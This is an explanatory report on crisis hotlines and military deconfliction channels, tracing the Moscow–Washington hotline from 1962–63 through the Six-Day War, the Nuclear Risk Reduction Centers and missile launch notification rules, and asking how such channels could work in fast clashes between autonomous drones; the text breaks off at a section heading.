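# Crisis Hotlines and Military Deconfliction Channels in Machine-Speed Incidents

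## What crisis channels do, and what changes when machines act in seconds

Crisis communication channels are standing arrangements that let rival governments or their armed forces reach each other quickly when an accident or a misread manoeuvre could lead to war. The best known is the crisis hotline, a direct link between governments or defence leaders reserved for emergencies. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. States have since added lines between military staffs, offices that exchange notices of missile launches, agreed signals for ships and aircraft that meet, and third countries that carry messages. All of these depend on people to read, judge and act on messages. Some weapons can now detect a target and fire within seconds, with no human decision in between, and it is uncertain how much a message between people can achieve in that time.

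Suppose two states, A and B, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. A drone from each side comes within range of the other. One fires, the other fires back, and both fall into the sea four seconds after the first shot. Neither government knows of any order from its own side to fire, or what the other side ordered. Each has to find out whether the other meant to fire, preferably before its own forces respond.

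Governments have begun to prepare for such incidents. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Governments are also preparing to use more autonomous weapons. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described US plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

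### Who talks to whom

What a channel can do depends largely on who sits at each end of it.

| Kind of channel | Who talks to whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Heads of state or government, over a crisis hotline | The Direct Communications Link between Moscow and Washington, which carries text |
| Defence chiefs | Defence ministers or senior commanders | The Defense telephone link between the United States and China |
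| Operations centres | Military staffs with forces in the same area, over a deconfliction line | The US–Russian line over Syria |
| Notification offices | Duty officers who exchange set-format notices around the clock | The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow |
| Crews at the point of contact | Ships or aircraft that meet, using radio and an encounter code | The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) |
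| Intermediaries | A third state or person, between governments without a usable direct channel | Messages between Washington and Tehran through other countries |

Many rivals keep several channels because a president can commit a government but takes time to reach and brief, while a ship's crew can answer a radio call at once but can speak only for the ship. As of 2020, India and Pakistan had one line between their foreign ministries and another between their directors of military operations, but none between their nuclear command authorities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Other lines cover a single subject. The United States and Russia run a link for cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, according to the Crypto Museum, a website on cipher equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022)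 lists a US–Chinese line for space.

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) distinguishes crisis management, the purpose of the superpowers' original link between leaders, from crisis prevention, the purpose of most lower-level lines between militaries. If two navies can settle a mishap between themselves, they don't need to involve anyone more senior.

States that have a crisis line may not use it. South Korea and China set up lines between their navies and air forces in 2008 to prevent accidental clashes. By 2020 they had reportedly used those lines only a handful of times and had never tried them in a simulated crisis, according to the Arms Control Association. A line also doesn't make its users conciliatory. Miller calls the hotline only a conduit, and cites Henry Kissinger's account of using it in 1971 to keep up the pressure on Moscow.

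### Four jobs and their deadlines

Writers on nuclear strategy usually give hotlines three purposes: managing a crisis, keeping a war limited and ending a war. *Call me maybe hotlines and global catastrophic risk*, a study for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, uses the same division. It works well for judging how far a conflict has gone, but when judging whether a channel is fast enough, it is more useful to look at when a message is sent relative to the act it concerns. The two sides can use a channel to give notice before an act, separate their forces during it, explain it afterwards, and bargain over an end to the conflict.

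Delay matters least for advance notice. If State A plans a missile test and tells State B the day before, the message can spend hours in offices and with translators without harm, because State A sets the date and can allow time for this. A 1971 US–Soviet agreement provided for notice of launches that the other side might misread.

There is far less time to separate forces, because speed and distance set the deadline. Suppose the two drones fly towards each other at 50 metres per second each, starting five kilometres apart, with weapons that reach two kilometres. The gap closes at 100 metres per second, so they are in range after 30 seconds. Two duty officers who already have the tracks on their screens might just manage a call in that time, but two presidents would not. Military staffs can avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand who flies where, so that most of the work happens earlier,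 in the notice stage.

An explanation has to arrive before the other side's next decision to use force, and the time available depends on who or what makes that decision. When India launched a missile into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022, Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike, and the two countries reportedly did not use their hotline, as *Call me maybe* notes. An explanation could still have influenced the people weighing that strike. In the strait, an explanation may come too late. If B's rules allow its remaining drones to fire on any A drone after a loss, the next shot could come seconds after the first.

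Bargaining over an end to a conflict can take days, because each side has to make proposals and consult at home. A slow channel is enough for this if it stays open. Thomas Schelling, the strategist who first suggested a Washington–Moscow link, held that without explicit negotiation nobody could count on the two sides to find limits to a war in time. Haste can also do harm. Miller cites research on the 1967 Arab–Israeli war which found that leaders were so busy with hotline messages that they failed to take account of an important meeting between diplomats.

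### The steps of a crisis message

The end-to-end time is the figure to compare with these deadlines. It runs from an event until a message about it changes what the other side's forces do. Transmission is only a small part of it. People must also detect the event, establish what happened, authorise a message, connect to the other side, translate and authenticate the message, decide what to do about it, and send orders to the forces. Some of these steps can overlap, but all of them must be finished before the other side's forces act again.

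Even detection can go wrong. A's operations room will probably first see a lost signal, which could mean a crash, jamming or a shootdown. In 1961 the US Strategic Air Command lost its link to NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, and with it the data from three missile warning systems. Its officers wondered whether an attack had begun, but the link had failed by accident (Walker and Wehsener, *To the Point of Failure*, 2022).

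Staff then have to establish what happened from telemetry, recordings and operators' accounts. A mistake at this stage undermines every later step. In the spring of 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board, according to a CNN report summarised in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026). If US officials had called Beijing at that moment to explain why their forces were closing in, they would have given a false reason.

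Next, someone with the authority to speak for A has to approve a message. Admitting that one's own drone fired first is politically damaging, and a duty officer may be unwilling to do so on the government's behalf. Walker and Wehsener list the distance between the people who operate a channel and the people who decide to use it as an institutional cause of failure.

Connecting requires a working line and a person at the other end. On 11 September 2001, Vladimir Putin, worried by the raised alert level of US nuclear forces, tried to speak to George W. Bush, but the White House could not reach Bush aboard Air Force One. That day, NORAD also asked three times for a representative of the Federal Aviation Administration, the civil aviation regulator, to join a conference call. The representative who joined fourteen minutes after the first request knew nothing about emergency procedures. Both delays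 arose within a single government.

Accurate translation takes time. On the first Moscow–Washington link, each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments chose text over a telephone because calls would depend too much on rapid translation, while text gave leaders time to read carefully before replying. In *Securing the Signal*, Steins (2025) suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected", which would leave less to translate and misread. Authentication means establishing that a message comes from the claimed sender, is unaltered and was properly authorized. This has become harder now that anyone can fake a leader's voice or face.

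B's leaders then compare the message with their own sensor data and decide whether to believe it. If they choose to hold fire, the order has to pass through headquarters to the units and then to the machines. A drone out of radio contact will not receive it. Better cables and instant machine translation would speed up the exchange, but people would still need time to find out what happened, approve a message and decide how to answer one.

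### Who can receive a message when nobody is aboard

An uncrewed platform is a vehicle with nobody aboard. The term does not specify who or what decides to fire, but whether a message can have any effect during a clash depends on that.

A pilot on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone and fires its weapons over a data link. That pilot can receive a message much as a cockpit crew would. Headquarters can order a halt, and a warning from another aircraft can reach the pilot if the drone carries a radio that relays it. All of this stops when the data link fails.

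Under supervised autonomous operation, the system selects and carries out its own actions while a person watches and can stop it. The supervisor can receive a message but may not be able to use it in time, particularly when one person watches twenty drones and has five seconds to object. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that faster AI-enabled operations shorten the window for human judgement, and that commanders may rely on an AI recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, draws a similar lesson from the case of the Chinese vessel, where people were in charge throughout but were acting on bad information.

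*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, defines them as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. No one is operating the weapon during a clash, but a message can still reach the commander who launched it. The commander may be able to recall the drone if a link exists, and can at least hold back the next one.

Governments do not use terms like "autonomous" consistently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common vocabulary across services, agencies and countries. Two officers on a crisis line could both say "autonomous" and mean quite different degrees of human control.

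The exchange over the strait is a machine-speed incident, a clash in which automated systems act and react faster than people can assess and intervene. The replies are more dangerous than the first shot. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares opposing autonomous weapons to the trading programs behind stock-market flash crashes, in which automated sales set off further automated sales. Weapons in a similar loop could escalate a clash before anyone stepped in. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders toughen their border policies to look strong in negotiations and program them directly into their drones. One boundary violation then triggers an automated response that crosses a deeper boundary, and the other side's drones respond in kind.

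Both accounts are scenarios, and no war has yet begun this way, but they show that earlier crisis management could take time for granted. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) attribute the superpowers' success in keeping proxy wars from growing into a direct war partly to bilateral communication and partly to decision timelines of several hours. A hotline to the other capital is much less useful when leaders don't have those hours.

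### When the sender does not know why its machine acted

Suppose A and B manage to open a line, and B asks whether A meant to fire. If A had lost a crewed aircraft, it might have had the pilot's last radio calls to go on. With an autonomous drone, A's officials can check fairly quickly whether anyone gave an order to fire. Finding out whether the drone's rules permitted the shot takes longer, because engineers need its settings and logs, and some of those are on the seabed. Working out why the software classed B's drone as a threat could take weeks, and the engineers may never be sure.

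Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes a case very close to this one. An American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the system is doing is unintended. This message is valuable because the US can send it before anyone has diagnosed the fault, but an attacker who wanted to delay the response would send the same message.

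Proof is hard to provide, and A could hand over every log it had without convincing B. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron signatures. No comparable measurement exists for neural networks. Researchers can study a network's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

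A may also have no clear answer to give. Suppose A's leaders had changed the firing rules a week earlier to look firm, and the drone followed those rules. The shot would then be the result of a policy they chose, even though nobody in A chose to fire it. A could truthfully call the shot unintended, but B would have good reason to worry more about the policy, because A's other drones in the strait follow it too.

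A's best early message is therefore probably about what its forces will do next. It can tell B that it knows of no order to fire, that it has not found the cause, and that its drones will stay ten kilometres back from the line until morning. Steins recommends linking crisis messages to actions that the other side can verify. A withdrawal qualifies because B can watch the drones on radar, even though it cannot inspect A's chain of command overnight. A can make this offer only if it still has a working link to the drones or programmed them to turn back when the link fails.

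## The Moscow–Washington hotline

### The delays of October 1962

Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline after a crisis in which their leaders had struggled to exchange letters. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sought a way out in a long private letter to President John F. Kennedy. *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the US embassy's cabled text of the letter, records that a messenger brought it to the embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The letter reached the White House at 9:15 that evening, about eleven and a half hours later.

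The letter was in Russian and about 3,000 words long. Embassy staff translated it, enciphered it and sent it as a telegram to the State Department, which deciphered it and passed it on. The embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m. Moscow time, so translation probably took a little over two hours and the remaining steps about nine.

Published figures differ on how long Khrushchev's letter took to reach Kennedy. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), an article on a specialist communications blog, gives nearly 12 hours, while Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*, gives more than 12. Much of the difference probably comes from where writers start and stop counting. The delay is about nine hours if counted from the date on the telegram, but more than eleven and a half if counted from when Khrushchev finished the letter, or until Kennedy had read it.

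The delay also made the order of events unclear. Before the White House had finished its reply, Moscow sent a second, tougher message. On 27 October Kennedy's advisers were still trying to work out whether Khrushchev had written the long letter before or after a contradictory message to the UN secretary-general.

Both leaders then turned to the press and radio, which were faster than their embassies. Kennedy's staff gave his reply of 27 October to both the Soviet embassy and the press, according to *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962). Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the missiles over Radio Moscow the next day. Kennedy answered the broadcast at once, "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). Broadcasting saved hours, but it committed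 each leader in front of his allies and public, leaving little room for a quiet concession.

### The 1963 memorandum

Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had proposed a direct link in 1958, and the two governments had discussed one before the crisis without agreeing. In December 1962 the United States proposed it again as a separate measure. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department summary, Washington wanted to reserve the link for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation, but saw no need to list them in advance. The two sides signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

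The memorandum provided for a terminal with teleprinters in each country and two routes between them. The main route was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the backup was a radio circuit through Tangier. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Prompt delivery mattered because the American terminal was in the Pentagon, across the river from the president.

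The machines enciphered messages with one-time tape. A teleprinter turned each letter into five electrical pulses, written here as ones and zeros. The cipher machine compared each digit with the next digit on a tape of random ones and zeros, and sent 0 if they matched and 1 if they differed. If the letter was 10110 and the tape read 01101, the line carried 11011. A machine at the other end held an identical tape, and the same comparison turned 11011 back into 10110. An eavesdropper without the tape could not recover the text, as long as the digits were truly random and nobody used a tape twice.

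This method also meant that neither government had to show the other its secret techniques, because a Norwegian firm sold the cipher machine commercially for about $1,000. Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent and had a courier take them to its embassy in the other capital, which passed them to the terminal there.

Operators tested the line around the clock, Washington on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones, with messages that were supposed to avoid politics. A linguist who worked on the first machines recalled that the Pentagon often sent baseball scores and the Kremlin preferred Russian literature, AFP (2023) reported. The tests were useful because the cable was vulnerable. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up.

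### Text instead of voice

The original proposal was for a telephone. Negotiators chose teleprinters partly to give leaders time and spare them hurried interpretation, but also because a leader who had to reply on the spot by telephone might lose his temper or phrase something badly. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) describes the teleprinter as the cooler medium. Security was another reason, because engineers in the 1960s could not scramble speech well enough for conversations between leaders. The better methods that appeared in the 1970s were national secrets that neither side would share.

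In Washington, the duty translator first made a quick sight translation of each Russian message to judge whether to call the president at once. A rough written translation followed, and later an official one prepared with the State Department. The president's advisers could therefore start work within minutes and check the Russian original if the exact wording mattered.

Written messages could still be misunderstood. In 1967 the American operators asked Moscow how to address Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, and were told to use "Comrade Kosygin", which they did. The Soviet ambassador, who was at the Moscow end, later said his colleagues had wondered whether President Lyndon Johnson was making fun of them.

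Text is also a clumsy way to negotiate, because every proposal must be drafted, approved and translated. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline was a poor channel for bargaining and that a less prominent channel was still needed alongside it.

### From teleprinters to e-mail

Later agreements replaced the equipment but kept the messages written. In September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the American-led Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites. These came into service in January 1978. The radio circuit through Tangier then closed, and the cable became the backup.

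A July 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send maps, charts and photographs. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* dates their installation to 1985, while the Arms Control Association says they became operational in 1986. The teleprinters stayed in use alongside them until 1988. A teleprinter sent 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's 1962 letter would have taken about 45 minutes to send. The fax standard in the agreement allowed a page to be sent in 6 to 15 seconds. Since January 2008 the link has been a dedicated computer network that runs over satellites and fibre-optic cable, with e-mail for messages between the leaders and chat for the operators.

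The presidents have a separate telephone connection, the Direct Voice Link, which appears to date from a 1990 agreement. They use it for routine business and usually schedule calls so that interpreters can be present.

### The Six-Day War

The hotline was first used in November 1963, when Washington told Moscow that Kennedy had been assassinated. It first carried an exchange about a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt, starting a war that also drew in Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States was close to Israel, and both had warships in the Mediterranean. Over the next six days the line carried 20 messages. Clerks noted the times on many of them, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces the State Department's edition of these records.

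| Date | Sender | Content | Sent | Reached other terminal | Reached Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Kosygin | The great powers should stop the fighting | 7:47 | 7:59 | 8:15 |
| 8 June | Johnson | US aircraft are flying towards the USS Liberty to investigate | 11:17 | 11:24 | |
| 8 June | Kosygin | He has told Egypt's president | 12:20 | 12:23 | 12:30 |
| 10 June | Kosygin | Israel must stop or the USSR may act, including militarily | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:05 |
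| 10 June | Johnson | Israel has promised a ceasefire | 9:39 | Not recorded | |
| 10 June | Kosygin | Israel is still advancing | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:05 |
| 10 June | Johnson | Has Moscow pressed Syria to stop? | 10:58 | Not recorded | |
| 10 June | Kosygin | Moscow has contacted Damascus | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 |
| 10 June | Johnson | The fighting appears to be ending | 11:58 | 11:59 | |

All times are morning or early afternoon in Washington. Eight of Kosygin's messages that week, including three not shown here, took 8 to 43 minutes to reach the president after dispatch, and typically about 15 minutes. That was far faster than in 1962.

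Kosygin's opening message shows that speed alone did not make a message useful. Johnson had known about the war for more than three hours when the message arrived. It proposed no concrete step and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan were already fighting. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders had drafted it before the war and sent it to gain time. They find nothing in it that could not have waited a few hours for ordinary diplomatic channels.

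On 6 June Kosygin could reach Johnson over the hotline in minutes, but slower communications elsewhere undid that advantage. At 10:02 a.m. Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin did not answer for eight hours. Meanwhile the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without withdrawal. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was advising Johnson in Washington, recalled that Kosygin by then no longer wanted that text. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson blamed a Soviet communications problem. Moscow's link to its mission in New York was so slow that instructions did not reach the ambassador in time, and a deputy foreign minister finally telephoned on an open line.

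#### The aircraft sent towards the Liberty

Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast on 8 June. Israel said the attack was a mistake. Hours earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered the ship to stay 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war, but it never received the order. The attack began at about 8 a.m. Washington time. *Memorandum for the Record* (Gettys, 1967), a log kept at the Pentagon, records that word arrived there by telephone at 9:11. Nobody in Washington yet knew who had attacked.

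The Sixth Fleet, the US fleet in the Mediterranean, ordered armed aircraft to launch from two carriers. Egypt was already accusing the Americans of fighting on Israel's side, so Soviet observers might have mistaken the flight for a raid on Egypt. At 10:15 a State Department official telephoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington and told him that the aircraft were going only to investigate. At 11:00 Johnson approved a hotline message with the same explanation. It reached the Soviet terminal at 11:24, almost three and a half hours after the attack began.

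The White House's message was out of date by the time it reached Moscow. The fleet had ordered all strike aircraft back at 10:40, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, but the White House apparently did not know this. If the aircraft had flown on, the fleet estimated they would have reached the ship at about 11:15, nine minutes before Moscow received the message. The message also did not mention that the fleet commander had declared the attackers hostile and authorised the pilots to destroy them if necessary.

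Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline, Simon and Simon report, although his embassy had heard about it more than an hour earlier. He passed the news to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson called it a very successful use of the line and said that it had made a big impression on the Russians. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators the next day that this was what the line had been invented for, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. Rusk also told Israel's ambassador that Israel's quick admission might have avoided very serious consequences.

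It is unknown whether the message averted a clash, because the American records contain no evidence that Soviet commanders had noticed the aircraft, misread them and considered a response. The message probably did reassure Kosygin about American intentions.

#### The threat of 10 June

Two days later Israeli forces were advancing in Syria, Moscow's closest ally in the region. Kosygin wrote that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military", which might lead to a clash between the superpowers. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military", which he could hardly have done with a sentence heard over a telephone.

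Johnson's advisers debated whether a polite answer would look like retreat. He sent a calm one, but Washington also sent a military signal that morning. Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* gives the recollections of CIA director Richard Helms. While Johnson was out of the room, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the move to Moscow immediately. Johnson approved the move when he returned.

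Deciding on and drafting a message now took longer than sending it. Johnson approved his first reply 25 minutes after receiving Kosygin's threat and his second 45 minutes after receiving the next message. But Kosygin's second message that day, which disputed Johnson's account of the ceasefire, left Moscow five minutes after Johnson's left Washington.

The hotline carried the threat as well as the replies to it, and it was useful for comparing information. The United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus, so Johnson asked Kosygin to press the Syrians, and Kosygin confirmed that he had contacted them. But the fighting was ending for several reasons. US officials were also pressing the Israeli ambassador, and Israel told the United Nations that it regarded the ceasefire as in effect. Thompson remembered that tension eased after the Americans saw this in the televised Security Council proceedings.

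### Later messages

No official list of the line's uses is public. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes of use during the Cold War, the first in 1967. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* lists messages about the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974 and the Israeli invasion of Lebanon in 1982, among others. After the Cold War, the presidents used the line over the Gulf War in 1991 and Iraq in 2003.

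During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Israel recovered from a surprise attack and made rapid gains against Egypt and Syria. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed that both superpowers send troops, then warned that Moscow might send troops alone. AFP reports that this warning was sent over the hotline but cites no transmission record. President Richard Nixon, deep in the Watergate scandal, was in no state to respond, and his aides believed he was drinking heavily. The aides, led by Henry Kissinger, raised the alert level of US forces and sent Brezhnev a measured reply. Brezhnev backed down after seeing both the military preparations and the reply. The 1963 hotline agreement required prompt delivery of messages to the head of government, but it could not ensure that he was fit to answer.

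In 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the line to denounce the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, in what he later called the sharpest message of his presidency. Soviet troops were already in the country, and they stayed after the message. A year later he warned of serious consequences if the Soviet Union invaded Poland to crush the trade union movement Solidarity. The Soviet Union did not invade, but the warning was only one of the factors its leaders had to consider. AFP also lists President Barack Obama's 2016 protest over Russian interference in the US election among the line's uses, though other accounts say the message went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

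Leaders sometimes used the line for messages it was not designed to carry. Johnson used it to tell Moscow about the Apollo space missions. Carter once sent Brezhnev a personal note, and the Soviets objected that this was an improper use of the line.

### Did the line prevent escalation?

Two weeks after the 1967 war, Johnson told Kosygin at a summit that the hotline had helped them "alleviate the situation". The State Department, in its summary of the 1963 agreement, likewise says the link has proved its worth. Simon and Simon tested Johnson's claim against the full exchange and found it only partly justified. They credit the peaceful outcome of 10 June mainly to level-headed decisions in Washington. The hotline helped Johnson send a restrained reply, but he could have used it just as efficiently to send a threat.

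The clearest evidence that a hotline message changed anything comes from a smaller matter, Johnson's complaint on 6 June 1967 about Soviet press reports that American forces were taking part in the war. American diplomats had already made the same complaint through ordinary channels with little result. After Johnson's message, the Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether they had seen US aircraft join the fighting. They had not, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. This is close to a controlled comparison because the complaint stayed the same, but both the channel and the sender's rank changed, so it is unclear which made the difference. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American officials kept working to rebut an accusation that Moscow had already checked and found false.

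Elsewhere, the evidence that the hotline helped is mostly that leaders exchanged messages and no superpower war followed. But war was also avoided in crises when they did not use it. In November 1979, a false alarm at NORAD seemed to show a full-scale Soviet missile attack. In November 1983, a NATO exercise called Able Archer led Soviet officials to fear that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. By available accounts, neither government used the hotline either time. Leaders may also be most willing to send messages when they already want to avoid a war. Counting peaceful outcomes would therefore exaggerate how much the messages contributed.

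Speed can also be a disadvantage. On 10 June 1967 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, sent an officer to lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time they met, the leaders' exchange had made the question moot. Simon and Simon point out that if the morning had gone badly, Moscow would have made its decision without the answer.

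### What is known about the link in 2025 and 2026

According to Maranzani's account, updated in May 2025, the hotline is still in use and tested every hour. The last upgrade with public details is the 2008 computer network.

The hotline's recent use is harder to establish. A 1985 presidential directive allowed only the president to decide whether to disclose that a message had been sent. In DW's *Ukraine war* (2023), the historian Bernd Greiner said that nobody outside knew whether the two sides had used the line since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A lack of reported messages in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the line was idle. Reports of telephone calls between the presidents don't show that it was used either, because such calls go over the separate voice link.

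Greiner was more worried about the levels below the presidents, where he said contact between diplomats and especially between armed forces had virtually broken off. In 1967 Kosygin and Johnson could draw on ambassadors, negotiators at the United Nations and officials who telephoned each other during the day. Without those contacts, a hotline message may still arrive within seconds, but each leader has fewer ways to check what it means.

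## Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and advance notice of missile launches

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are notification offices in Washington and Moscow, connected by a link below the presidential level that stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine. Their main purpose is to keep each side from mistaking the other's missile test for an attack. A missile can fly between continents in about half an hour, so an explanation sent after the launch might arrive too late.

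In 1983 a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would help manage crises, keep the United States and the Soviet Union in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism and discuss nuclear doctrine. Under the much narrower agreement of 15 September 1987, the centres became offices for passing on the information that other agreements require. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation had insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the defence ministry.

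### How a notice travels

When the US Air Force plans to test a long-range missile, officials draft a notice and send it to the American centre, where a watch officer checks its format and its compliance with the treaty. After a further review, the centre sends it in English to Moscow, where Russian staff translate it. When a Russian notice arrives in Washington, the watch officer translates it and distributes it to the military, intelligence and other agencies concerned. If it is urgent, the officer telephones them before the written version is ready. The US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, a description archived in 2012, says officers work in three eight-hour shifts and an officer qualified in Russian is always on duty.

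Much of the time saved comes from set formats. Each kind of notice has an agreed layout and standard wording, so an officer knows where to find the date or the impact area, and a computer can sometimes translate the notice. Governments have also authorised these notices in advance, so senior officials don't have to approve each one. President Johnson's hotline replies in 1967, by contrast, had to wait for his own approval.

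Staff at both centres test the line every two hours. A successful test or an acknowledgement shows that the other centre is receiving messages, but not that a notice has reached the radar operators.

Most of the traffic is routine. Under New START, the treaty that then limited US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the American centre sent 1,182 notices and received 891 in 2022, or about six a day in total. By 2023 the centre was also exchanging messages with more than 50 other partners, under 13 treaties and agreements in all.

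The centres can also carry messages that don't fit a set format. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov count this as a success, though they acknowledge little public evidence on whether the centres have prevented accidental escalation.

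The centres began exchanging cyber notices in 2013, and by some accounts Obama's 2016 protest over election interference also went through them. Unlike a launch notice, such a protest requires senior officials to decide what to say and how hard to press.

### What governments have to announce

Four sets of rules cover missile launches, mainly those of ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel early and then coast along an arc. None covers drones or cruise missiles, which fly under power and can change course. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of the four.

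| Rules | Launches covered | How early | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours | Land-based missiles of shorter range |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | No fixed deadline | China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Test flights of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Launches from submerged submarines, air defence missiles |
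| China–Russia agreement, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in certain directions, and space rockets | Between 24 hours and 30 days | Shorter ranges, other directions, a few exempt launches |

The 1971 US–Soviet agreement required notice only of launches that would leave national territory in the other side's direction, while the 1988 agreement requires notice whatever the direction. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. It stays valid for four days, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, and the launching side can postpone or cancel the launch within that time without telling the other. The recipient therefore knows roughly what to expect and where, but doesn't know the hour of the launch.

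The Hague Code is a political commitment with 145 subscribing states. A notice under it gives the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the direction of flight. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out that the code sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define the missiles it covers. Liang's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (2026) says that subscribers have only recommended 24 hours' notice, and have done so in private, though some accounts give it as the rule. Compliance has been uneven. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending them in 2010.

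Russia wanted the 2009 launch notification agreement with China because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. One notice can cover several missiles fired within an hour, and a second notice must follow within 48 hours of the launch. After the first five years, each side may leave two launches a year unannounced. The two governments have extended the agreement to December 2030. Its limits on direction matter less as missile ranges grow. In 2021, for example, China tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit and could reach Russia even if launched away from it.

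India and Pakistan send their notices through their foreign ministries and diplomatic missions. Their agreement also bans test sites and missile flight paths within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, and impact points within 75 kilometres. Officials on both sides have complained of missing notices, and these distances offer some protection when a notice does not arrive. The agreement did not apply to the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 because it was a cruise missile, though even a rule that covered cruise missiles could not have produced advance notice of an accident.

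### China's short notice

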